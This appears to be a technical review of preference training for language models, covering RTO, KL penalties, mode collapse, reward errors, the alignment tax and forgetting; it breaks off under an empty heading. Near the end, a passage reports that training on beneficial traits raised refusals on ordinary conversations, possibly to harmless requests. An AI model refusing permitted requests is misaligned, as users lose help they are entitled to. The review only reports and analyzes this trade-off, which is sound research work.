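In Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), Zhong and colleagues use DPO's token-level credit as the reward for PPO. They first train a model with DPO, then train a policy with PPO, starting again from the fine-tuned model. Each token's reward is the DPO model's log-ratio times a constant, minus the usual KL penalty. The last token's reward also includes a score from a small reward model, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

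They compared the methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates in percent on two automatic benchmarks, adjusted to reduce the judge's preference for long answers on AlpacaEval 2 and for certain styles on Arena-Hard:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |

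RTO also matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data, and kept improving with more data after PPO had leveled off. Zhong and colleagues explain the advantage with a theorem about how many attempts it takes to find the best response. If responses are three tokens long and each token has two options, the search can take all 8 attempts when only whole responses are scored, but 4 can be enough when each token is scored, under an assumption about how concentrated the good responses are.

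The theorem assumes accurate token scores are available, but RTO has to infer them from choices between whole responses. In the comparison, PPO also used a single reward model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO combined a DPO model with a 1-billion-parameter reward model, so some of RTO's gain may come from combining two learned rewards, whose errors can partly cancel.

### Two limits and a controller

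PPO's clipping and the KL penalty both restrict how far the policy moves, but from different starting points. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so the starting point resets with every batch. If a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten batches, it grows about sixfold without exceeding a clipping limit of 1.2. The KL penalty measures the whole change because its reference model stays frozen. Neither limit directly measures change on prompts outside the training set, which matters for whether the penalty prevents forgetting.

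*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two limits increasingly conflict as the policy moves away from the reference model, because fewer policies are close to both the reference model and the current policy. Its method replaces the fixed reference with a blend of the original model and the current policy, proportional to π₀^α × πₜ^(1−α), where α is the weight on the original model. With a 72-billion-parameter model judging helpfulness, ordinary PPO beat the starting model 80.9% of the time, and two versions with the blended reference beat it 88.4% and 90.4% of the time.

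The blend also weakens the pull toward the original model. If training converges, the policy being optimized matches the current policy, so the part of the penalty that compares them becomes zero. The optimum is then the ordinary one with a penalty coefficient of αβ. With α = 0.5, this is the same target as halving β, although training may be more stable.

Choosing β is awkward because the same value can lead to different distances. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

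error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

With a target of 10 nats, a policy at 15 nats has an error of 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the policy stays at 15 nats, β doubles after 35 adjustments. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%. The team used targets of 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 nats for description. For summaries, it kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

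### Does the objective itself narrow the output?

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) wrote that the penalty preserves diversity and prevents a model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that has one under the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the optimum is nevertheless a narrow distribution, so even perfect optimization would produce one. The two positions are compatible, because a probability can be above zero and still be too small to matter, as it is for response A in the bottom row of the first table.

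Their argument uses the ratio between two responses at the optimum:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂)/β

Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the higher-reward response becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, it becomes only 2.7 times as likely. The objection is therefore strongest when the penalty is very weak and the rewards vary.

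If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. For example, if the reference model makes one correct answer 15 times as likely as another with the same reward, the first remains 15 times as likely at every β. The objective preserves this imbalance, and weakening the penalty does not reduce it.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favored. This is more collapse than the formula predicts, since the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimum. The training process must have added to the initial imbalance.

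One explanation, from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a real model may only be able to approximate the ideal target. Suppose a varied policy answers correctly 98% of the time at 1 nat from the base model, and a repetitive one 99.9% of the time at 5 nats. At β = 0.01, the varied policy has the higher objective, 0.970 against 0.949. At β = 0.001, the repetitive policy has the higher objective, 0.994 against 0.979. As β shrinks, even a small advantage in correctness eventually outweighs any difference in distance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes mode collapse to maximizing the average reward, and calls the usual explanation, too little exploration or too weak a penalty, incomplete.

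Reversing the order of the two models in the penalty is a less reliable remedy than the label "mode covering" suggests. In the three-response example at β = 1, a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π) moves the optimum to 0.32, 0.17 and 0.51, which puts more weight on C than the usual penalty does.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method picks a good response with high probability under the reference model, then raises the rewards of other good responses by enough to cancel their lower reference probabilities. At β = 0.1, a correct answer 15 times less likely than the chosen one would get a reward of 1.27 instead of 1. In many runs, the model then wrote 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.0 for GRPO. It also scored higher than GRPO on a separate reward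 model. A measure of difference in meaning did not improve, so the gain in diversity depends partly on the measure used.

### A wrong reward stays wrong

The formula for the optimum uses the reward model's scores even when they are wrong. Suppose C's true reward in the three-response example is 0, not the 2 that the reward model gave it. With correct rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the optimum at β = 1 would lower C from 0.10 to 0.07. With the mistaken score, it raises C to 0.37.

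| | Probability of C | Reward according to the reward model | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 0.0001 |

The true reward rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, the same pattern as in over-optimization. A strong penalty limits the damage from C, but it also limits how far the model can shift toward B, which is better than A. With correct rewards, the optimum at β = 1 would have a true reward of 0.40. No value of β reaches that with the mistaken score, because β scales correct and mistaken scores alike.

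Wang and colleagues make this objection to penalties in general, and their method changes the reward signal instead. They assume that the scores for a prompt's responses may be wrong, but only by a limited total amount. They then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same corrected scores. In practice, they add a bonus to GRPO for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely writes. The held-out reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The method guards against errors without identifying which scores are wrong, so correcting C's score would still take new evidence about C, such as a fresh comparison by a labeller.

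## What can preference training take away from a model, and why?

The KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point on the training prompts, but people use the model for other tasks too. A developer who trains a model to write better stories still wants it to translate French and answer questions about a passage. Training computes neither the reward nor the penalty on those tasks, so it can damage them without changing the numbers that developers watch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, called this kind of loss an "alignment tax".

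### Why retention is a constraint

The reward reflects only what labellers notice in responses to the training prompts. InstructGPT's training data were over 96% English. A labeller who compares two English stories about a frog cannot tell whether the model can still translate French, so the labeller's choice cannot discourage the model from getting worse at translation.

Preference training can harm abilities it doesn't target because a language model uses largely the same weights for everything it writes. An update that makes a friendly tone more likely in stories can also change the model's probabilities when it translates. If each ability had its own weights, the gradient of the reward would change only the weights for the abilities being trained.

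There is too little preference data to restore the abilities that such updates damage. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, while supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model together took about 65, less than 2% as much. The prompts for reinforcement learning also came without answers, so only the reward model's score indicated how good a response was.

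Ouyang and colleagues argue that if aligned models are worse at tasks people care about, people have an incentive to use unaligned ones, and might not adopt an alignment technique that causes large losses in ability.

A developer does not need preference training to improve translation, only to avoid making it much worse. That makes retention a constraint on the training. With R(π) for the average reward and Cₖ(π) for the score on task k, the problem is to

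maximize R(π) subject to Cₖ(π_ref) − Cₖ(π) ≤ εₖ for every task k

where εₖ is the largest loss the developer will accept on that task. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use a looser version, which subtracts the average loss over all tasks from the gain in preference accuracy. An average can hide a serious loss. If one task of five falls by 30 points and the other four rise by 7.5 each, the average loss is zero.

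Training rarely enforces the constraint directly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the same difference in scores, but notes that scores often take a lot of computation or are not differentiable. For example, marking an answer right or wrong does not show which way to move the weights. The paper therefore replaces the score with a differentiable loss that training can hold steady.

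The KL penalty is an easier substitute because it needs no examples of other tasks. But it measures change only on the training prompts. It also penalizes a nat of change equally whether the model has moved from one correct wording to another or from a right answer to a wrong one.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0. On the training prompts, it writes in the style people prefer with probability σ(θ), where σ is the same function as in DPO's loss. On questions outside the training set, it answers correctly with probability σ(2 − θ). Only style earns a reward, so training raises θ:

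| θ | Preferred style, trained prompts | Correct answer, untrained prompts | KL on trained prompts | KL on untrained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

At θ = 1, the measured KL divergence slightly overstates the change on the untrained prompts. At θ = 3, the divergence is 0.50 nats on the prompts the developer measures and 1.01 nats on the untrained prompts, which nobody measures, and the model answers most of the untrained questions incorrectly.

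If the preferred style earns a reward of 1 and any other style earns 0, the formula for the optimum gives θ = 1/β, so the last row is the target at β = 0.33. A developer who accepts a loss of at most 10 points on the questions has to stop at θ = 0.73. This requires β = 1.37 and raises the preferred style only to 0.67. The developer can't determine this value of β from the training prompts. In a model whose answers to the questions didn't depend on θ, the same 0.50 nats would cause no loss on the questions, and β = 1.37 would give up most of the gain in style for no benefit.

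This can happen even when the two abilities don't conflict. Suppose the model has a second parameter φ, also starting at 0, and the probability of a correct answer is σ(2 − θ + φ). Setting both parameters to 3 gives 0.95 on style and keeps 0.88 on the questions. But the reward doesn't depend on φ, so its gradient with respect to φ is zero and φ stays at 0. Adding training examples of the old task would give φ a nonzero gradient, which is the idea behind mixing pretraining text into preference training, covered in a later section.

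### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with supervised learning. They then trained each with PPO for 256,000 episodes against a 6-billion-parameter reward model, with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.02. Finally, they tested the models on public benchmarks that the training had not targeted.

SQuADv2 asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP asks questions that require counting or comparing numbers in a passage. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a description. The fourth test is translation from French to English. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter model, with and without worked examples in the prompt:

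| Test | GPT-3, no examples | After PPO, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | After PPO, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 69.8 | 52.0 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 35.3 | 27.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 75.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 39.9 | 26.6 |

The losses after preference training range from about 3 points on HellaSwag to about 21 F1 points on SQuADv2. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Reinforcement learning did not cause all of these losses, because models that had only supervised fine-tuning also scored lower on several tests.

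Other scores rose. Accuracy without examples went from 56% to 70% on a test of whether a passage supports a conclusion. The share of answers that were both true and informative went from 25% to 75% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

The researchers also tested whether a stronger KL penalty would prevent the losses. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β in steps up to 2, a hundred times the usual value, and measured the divergence from GPT-3 itself. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. One would expect this if divergence on customers' prompts barely predicts ability on reading tests. Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the losses and reduced the reward only slightly.

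### Do larger models lose less?

The largest InstructGPT model lost the most. With worked examples in the prompt, SQuADv2 scores fell by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. Translation scores fell by 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4 BLEU points at the same sizes.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that preference training made their small models worse on a wide range of tests. But their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well as before when it did.

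The two teams used different data, base models and training settings, any of which could explain the disagreement. More recently, *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters under one training configuration and found that the losses didn't depend consistently on size. So a developer can't assume that a larger model will avoid these losses, and has to measure them.

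### One training run, three different losses

A single preference-training run can preserve a model's performance on one task and ruin it on another. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on 549 comparisons about company filings, and repeated the run with eight random seeds. In 378 of the comparisons, the preferred response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened version without its figures and dates. In the other 171, the preferred response called the right software tool and the rejected one called a wrong tool.

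Yuan then tested three tasks, with 160 items each. In extraction, the model reads a passage and writes a company's stock symbol, a section and a date in three labelled fields. In tool calling, it writes a structured command. In routing, it answers with one of five fixed labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

| Task | In the preference data? | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | No | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 |
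| Tool calling | Yes | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 |
| Routing | No | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 |

Studies of forgetting often report "no significant difference", which can mean that the test was too small to detect one. Yuan set a stricter standard before most of the runs. A task counted as preserved only if the 90% confidence intervals for the change lay within 5 points of zero and the change was also within that range for at least seven of the eight seeds. Extraction passed, but tool calling narrowly failed because one interval reached −5.3.

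The comparisons contained neither extraction nor routing, so missing data alone can't explain the pattern. Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a bare label is least like the long answers the comparisons favored, but three tasks are too few to establish that. The model had also learned routing just before preference training, in a brief round of supervised fine-tuning, so the skill may have been more fragile than an ability from pretraining.

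The run also shows that a change in probability can be a poor predictor of a change in performance, even on the same task. The log-probability of the correct answers fell by 1.04 nats per token in tool calling and 1.47 in routing, but routing lost more than eight times as many points. Yuan's models always wrote their most probable token, so a correct token could lose much of its probability without changing the answer, as long as it remained the most probable.

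Two common safeguards did not prevent the damage. Training changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters, and the objective included a term to keep the preferred responses likely. That term worked as intended, and at least 96% of the growing gap between preferred and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely. Yuan did not run the training without this term, so the study doesn't show which part of the objective hurt routing.

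### Which comparisons do the most damage?

Kim and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in individual comparisons. They measured how strongly the starting model favored one response in a pair by comparing the average log-probability per token it gave each response. If the model already strongly favors the preferred response, more training on the pair teaches it little but still changes its weights. If it strongly favors the rejected response, reversing that preference takes a large change. They therefore expected pairs with a large gap in either direction to cause the most forgetting.

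They sorted the pairs into groups by this gap and trained a model with DPO on each group. The average drop in general test scores rose steadily from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group to 0.84 in the fourth, but preference accuracy improved by the same 3.33 points in both of those groups.

Length differences between the two responses also did harm. DPO sums log-ratios over all tokens, so a longer response can create a large margin through length alone. If the preferred response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token's log-probability has risen by 0.01, the margin is 1 nat even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. In groups sorted by length difference, the losses were 0.38, 0.82, 1.77 and 1.35 points.

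Kim and colleagues also expected more interference from comparisons that share vocabulary with general training data, but forgetting did not follow this pattern. The losses were 0.95, 1.43, 0.73 and 0.84 points, from the least similar group of comparisons to the most similar. Preference accuracy did improve less when the vocabulary was more similar, with a gain of 3.80 points in the least similar group and 2.61 in the most similar.

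### Changing the strength of DPO

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from the same base model and lasted 200 steps. Pollanen then used short probes to compare the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers, so a positive score means the model favors the right one.

In Mistral-7B, different abilities responded very differently:

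| β | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +2.81 | +4.44 | +4.25 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | +2.67 | −1.11 | +3.61 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | +2.72 | −1.09 | +3.67 |
| 0.1 | −0.38 | +2.47 | −1.24 | +2.02 |

Arithmetic hardly changed, format collapsed early, and logic scores were positive only at three settings between 0.008 and 0.012. In LLaMA-2-7B, logic scores tended to be worst at the settings where DPO separated preferred from rejected responses most clearly, with a correlation of −0.91. Choosing the setting with the best preference margin would have given a developer one of the worst logic scores.

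Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger alignment pressure. It is usually read as weaker pressure, because in the derivation of DPO a larger β penalizes moving away from the reference model more heavily. The results show how sensitive abilities are to β, but they are poor evidence about what a stronger KL penalty does.

The sweep also tested whether damage lasts. One set of runs trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and the other trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. The second set scored lower on format and on logic, where it averaged −0.12 over five seeds, against +0.29 for the first set. Pollanen concludes that lowering β does not undo earlier damage. But the second set also trained for twice as long, and there was no 400-step run at 0.01 to compare it with, so the extra training could explain the difference.

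Each score is based on only two to four probes. At β = 0.01, for example, Mistral's logic score of +0.04 was the average of −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62. The study is better evidence of uneven effects across abilities than of the size of any particular loss.

### Losses that standard tests miss

Developers usually look for forgetting with tests of knowledge and problem solving. Thede and colleagues trained models on legal or medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks that also cover default behavior, such as willingness to answer, and execution, such as keeping to a format or using tools. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% on instruction following, but lost 16.4% on tests in several languages, which a developer running only the first two tests would have missed.

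Across the study, DPO caused milder losses than supervised fine-tuning. When it followed supervised fine-tuning, it partly reversed the losses from that stage. The study started with models already tuned to follow instructions, so the results measure the losses from further training.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, measured how well models predict what people actually do. They compared 120 base models with aligned versions of the same models, using 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, for instance, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that shrinks with each round. The researchers gave each model the game so far and compared the probabilities it assigned to "accept" and "reject" with the person's choice.

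The base model predicted people better than the aligned model did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Prompt format does not explain the result, because the base model still predicted better about five times as often as the aligned model, both when the two received the same plain text and when they received the aligned model's chat format.

The ranking reversed for simpler decisions. Aligned models won about four times as often on one-round games and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that labellers approve of fair and cooperative responses, but people in long games bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. In one-round games, people stay closer to the textbook solution, and so do the aligned models' predictions.

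The effect appeared in all 23 model families, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one company's training. But most aligned models have had both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The counts also show how often one model predicted better, but not by how much.

### Evidence from a frontier laboratory

OpenAI's own tests in 2026 found no loss of capability from a small amount of alignment training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution about irreversible harm. They compared the result with a model that had the same amount of training on the standard mix alone:

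| Test | Standard mix | With 5% beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software engineering were statistically significant, and the other two were not. The new data therefore did not make the model worse on these four tests. The comparison can't show what reinforcement learning as a whole took away, because both models had been through it and any loss they shared would not appear in the table. The other 95% of the mix may have protected abilities that training on the new conversations alone would have damaged.

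### Erased, or only harder to elicit?

A lower score can mean that the model has lost some knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but no longer produces it when asked in the usual way. A different prompt or a little training may bring back a hidden ability, while a lost one has to be taught again. If developers try to remove a dangerous skill but training only hides it, someone else may be able to recover it.

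Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found both temporary and lasting loss in a single run. They trained a small transformer on the biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns and other details came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose details came only from B's list. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, then partly returned, although the model never saw those facts again. Recall then declined slowly and did not recover.

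The collapse came from a shift in the logits that all the old facts shared. Suppose the right hometown for someone in group A is Boston, and the model's logits are 5 for Boston, 3 for Chicago and 1 for Lyon. If training on new people adds 6 to Lyon's logit for every question, the model answers "Lyon". Boston still ranks above Chicago, so the fact isn't lost, and subtracting the 6 restores the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the transformer's logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline came from changes specific to each fact, which a common correction can't reverse.

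They also tested a pretrained language model, OLMo 2, with a billion parameters. Training on new facts again lowered its recall of facts it had known. This recall partly recovered as training continued when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they linked real products to their manufacturers. The researchers then removed the single largest direction of change from each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts in both cases. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

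The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same score on the new ones, which suggests that the edit did more than undo the training.

These were experiments on factual recall after training on new facts, not on preferences. A preference for one style also pushes many responses in the same direction, so a shared shift is plausible there too, but someone would have to test for it. Several tests can help:

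| Test | Sign that the ability survives | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompt, or worked examples in it | The score returns without training | Examples can teach a task; a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt |
| Brief training on a few old examples | The score also returns on old items outside those examples | The model may be learning the skill afresh |
| A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations | It finds the right answer there | The model may be unable to use what the classifier finds |
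| Removing part of the weight update | Old answers return | The edit may just reverse the training |

A model's recovery after brief retraining can be compared with the progress of a similar model that never had the ability. If the second model learns as quickly from the same examples, the first model's fast recovery is no evidence that any of the ability survived. Facts are easier to test than skills, because relearning one person's hometown doesn't teach the model another's.

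InstructGPT's scores can serve as a rough version of the prompt test. On DROP, the largest model lost 14.5 points without worked examples and 7.5 with them, so about half of the loss disappeared when the prompt showed what an answer should look like. Examples helped much less on the other tests, narrowing the gap only from 20.6 to 17.8 points on SQuADv2 and from 14.8 to 13.4 on translation. The remaining gap could be erased ability or ability that a few examples can't bring out.

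The routing errors in Yuan's experiment were also of two kinds. The share of answers that were not one of the five labels peaked at 19.6% midway through training and then fell to 10.6%. The model had invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Over the same run, the share of valid but wrong labels rose from 14.8% to 25.8%. This looks like a temporary disruption on top of a lasting decline, but Yuan did not test whether the lost routing skill could be recovered.

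Sometimes an apparent loss of ability comes from the scoring. Midway through Yuan's runs, extraction accuracy appeared to have fallen to 61.6% because the models had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and only exact matches counted as correct. When both forms were counted, accuracy was 98.8%.

### Changes that developers want

Developers want preference training to remove some of a base model's behaviors, such as answering questions with more questions. Another is making up information. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, GPT-3 did this 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Both changes might lower a model's score on a test of how well it imitates typical internet text.

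Other changes are good for some users and bad for others. Ouyang and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to say "I have no comment" unless they were certain. With this prompt, 94% of the largest PPO model's answers were true, but only 59% were both true and informative. That caution might suit a medical service but might not suit someone looking for ideas. Thede and colleagues likewise treat some shifts in behavior, such as shorter answers, as trade-offs that depend on the use rather than as damage.

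The constraint therefore requires choosing which tasks to protect and how much loss to accept on each. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use of the models, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. A drop on SQuADv2 mattered less to most of those customers than it would to a company that searches contracts for answers.

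Refusals are harder to judge because refusing can be right for one request and wrong for another. In OpenAI's experiment, training on beneficial traits raised refusals from 13.2% to 23.9% on alignment tests, many of which contain requests that a model should turn down. On ordinary conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Jagadeesh and colleagues call that a meaningful relative increase and say the model may have become somewhat more conservative in everyday use. Whether this made the model worse depends on how many of the extra refusals were to harmless requests, which is impossible to tell from the rate alone.

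## Why does training on a model's own outputs forget less than imitation?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate responses that usually come from people or another model, while reinforcement learning trains it on responses it has just generated. Several studies since 2025 have compared the two on tasks with verifiable rewards and found that reinforcement learning usually preserves more of the model's earlier abilities, even when both methods teach the new task about equally well.

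Imitation can greatly weaken a model's general abilities. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with their original models and found that scores on general abilities had dropped by an average of 33.2 points. Some of the models had learned to estimate the nutrients in a described meal, and such a model might reply to "Hello, world!" with a quantity of carbohydrate. One model recognized 99.6% of inputs unrelated to food before fine-tuning and 10.7% afterward.

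### Similar gains, different losses

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot policy to pick up a can in a simulator. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning on the language tasks, with a binary reward for success and no KL penalty. For imitation in mathematics and chemistry, they collected answers from stronger models and kept only the correct ones, so wrong examples can't be why the imitating models lost earlier abilities.

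Training a model harder tends to make it learn more and forget more, so one run of each method isn't enough to compare them. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. For each method, they found the best retention of old abilities at each level of accuracy on the new task. They measured retention on six tests of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding, and for the robot on opening and closing drawers. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with imitation, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Imitation showed the same trade-off on chemistry questions in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

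Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; or Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier. They then tested it on the other two, on harder mathematics and on two safety tests. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

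| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, imitation | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, imitation | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

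The models trained by imitation copied correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They gained more than GRPO on IFEval, so they may have forgotten more there partly because they learned more. But on Countdown they learned less than GRPO and still lost about 30 points or more on other tasks. They also got worse at conversation. The Llama model being trained won 41.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval before training, none after imitation on Countdown, and 42.0% after GRPO.

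### Why unfamiliar text does more damage

Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the logit of each token in the example by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose a model gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.98 and "So" 0.001, and the example uses "So". The push on "So" is 0.999, close to the maximum of 1, even though either word would do. If the model instead trained on its own samples, it would write "So" only about once in 1,000 tries, so the average push on that word would be at most about 0.001.

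*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked for such tokens in real training data. It calls them "confident conflicts", cases where the model is nearly certain of the next token but the example contains a different one. They formed a sizable cluster in the supervised data but were rare in text the model had written itself, where tokens were either likely or came at points where the model was unsure. The paper tested leaving the most conflicting tokens out of the loss and concluded that they cause most of the damage to general abilities.

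On this account, even a correct example can cause forgetting through its style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) derives the same effect in a simple classifier, where several labels count as correct and the training examples favor some of them. Learning that preference moves the boundary between right and wrong answers, which changes predictions the classifier used to get right.

### Many right answers, some nearer than others

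Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from where it started. Many distributions over responses would solve the new task, and they argue that reinforcement learning finds one near the original model, while imitation moves the model toward the distribution of the examples, however far away that is.

Researchers tested this on an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned two tasks together, recognizing items of clothing and telling even digits from odd ones. For an image of an even digit, any even digit was a correct label. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

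Suppose the classifier starts with a probability of 0.16 on each even digit and 0.04 on each odd one. These label schemes would all be fully correct for an even image:

| Labels for an even image | KL(trained ‖ original) |
|---|---|
| Each even digit equally often | 0.22 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.14 |
| Always 0 | 1.83 |

In the experiment, imitating the arbitrary labels in the last two rows caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which rewarded any even digit. The researchers also calculated, for each image, the correct labels closest to the original classifier's predictions. Imitating those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitating the outputs of a classifier already trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as the reinforcement learning had. So forgetting depended on the classifier's final distribution, regardless of which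 algorithm produced it.

Across all these runs, KL(original ‖ trained), the KL divergence between the original and trained classifiers measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the classifiers forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96). R² was 0.93 for the reverse divergence, KL(trained ‖ original), 0.34 to 0.58 for changes in the weights, and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in the internal activations. The result is useful because a developer can measure the divergence on the new task without choosing which old abilities to test.

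### The theorem and its assumptions

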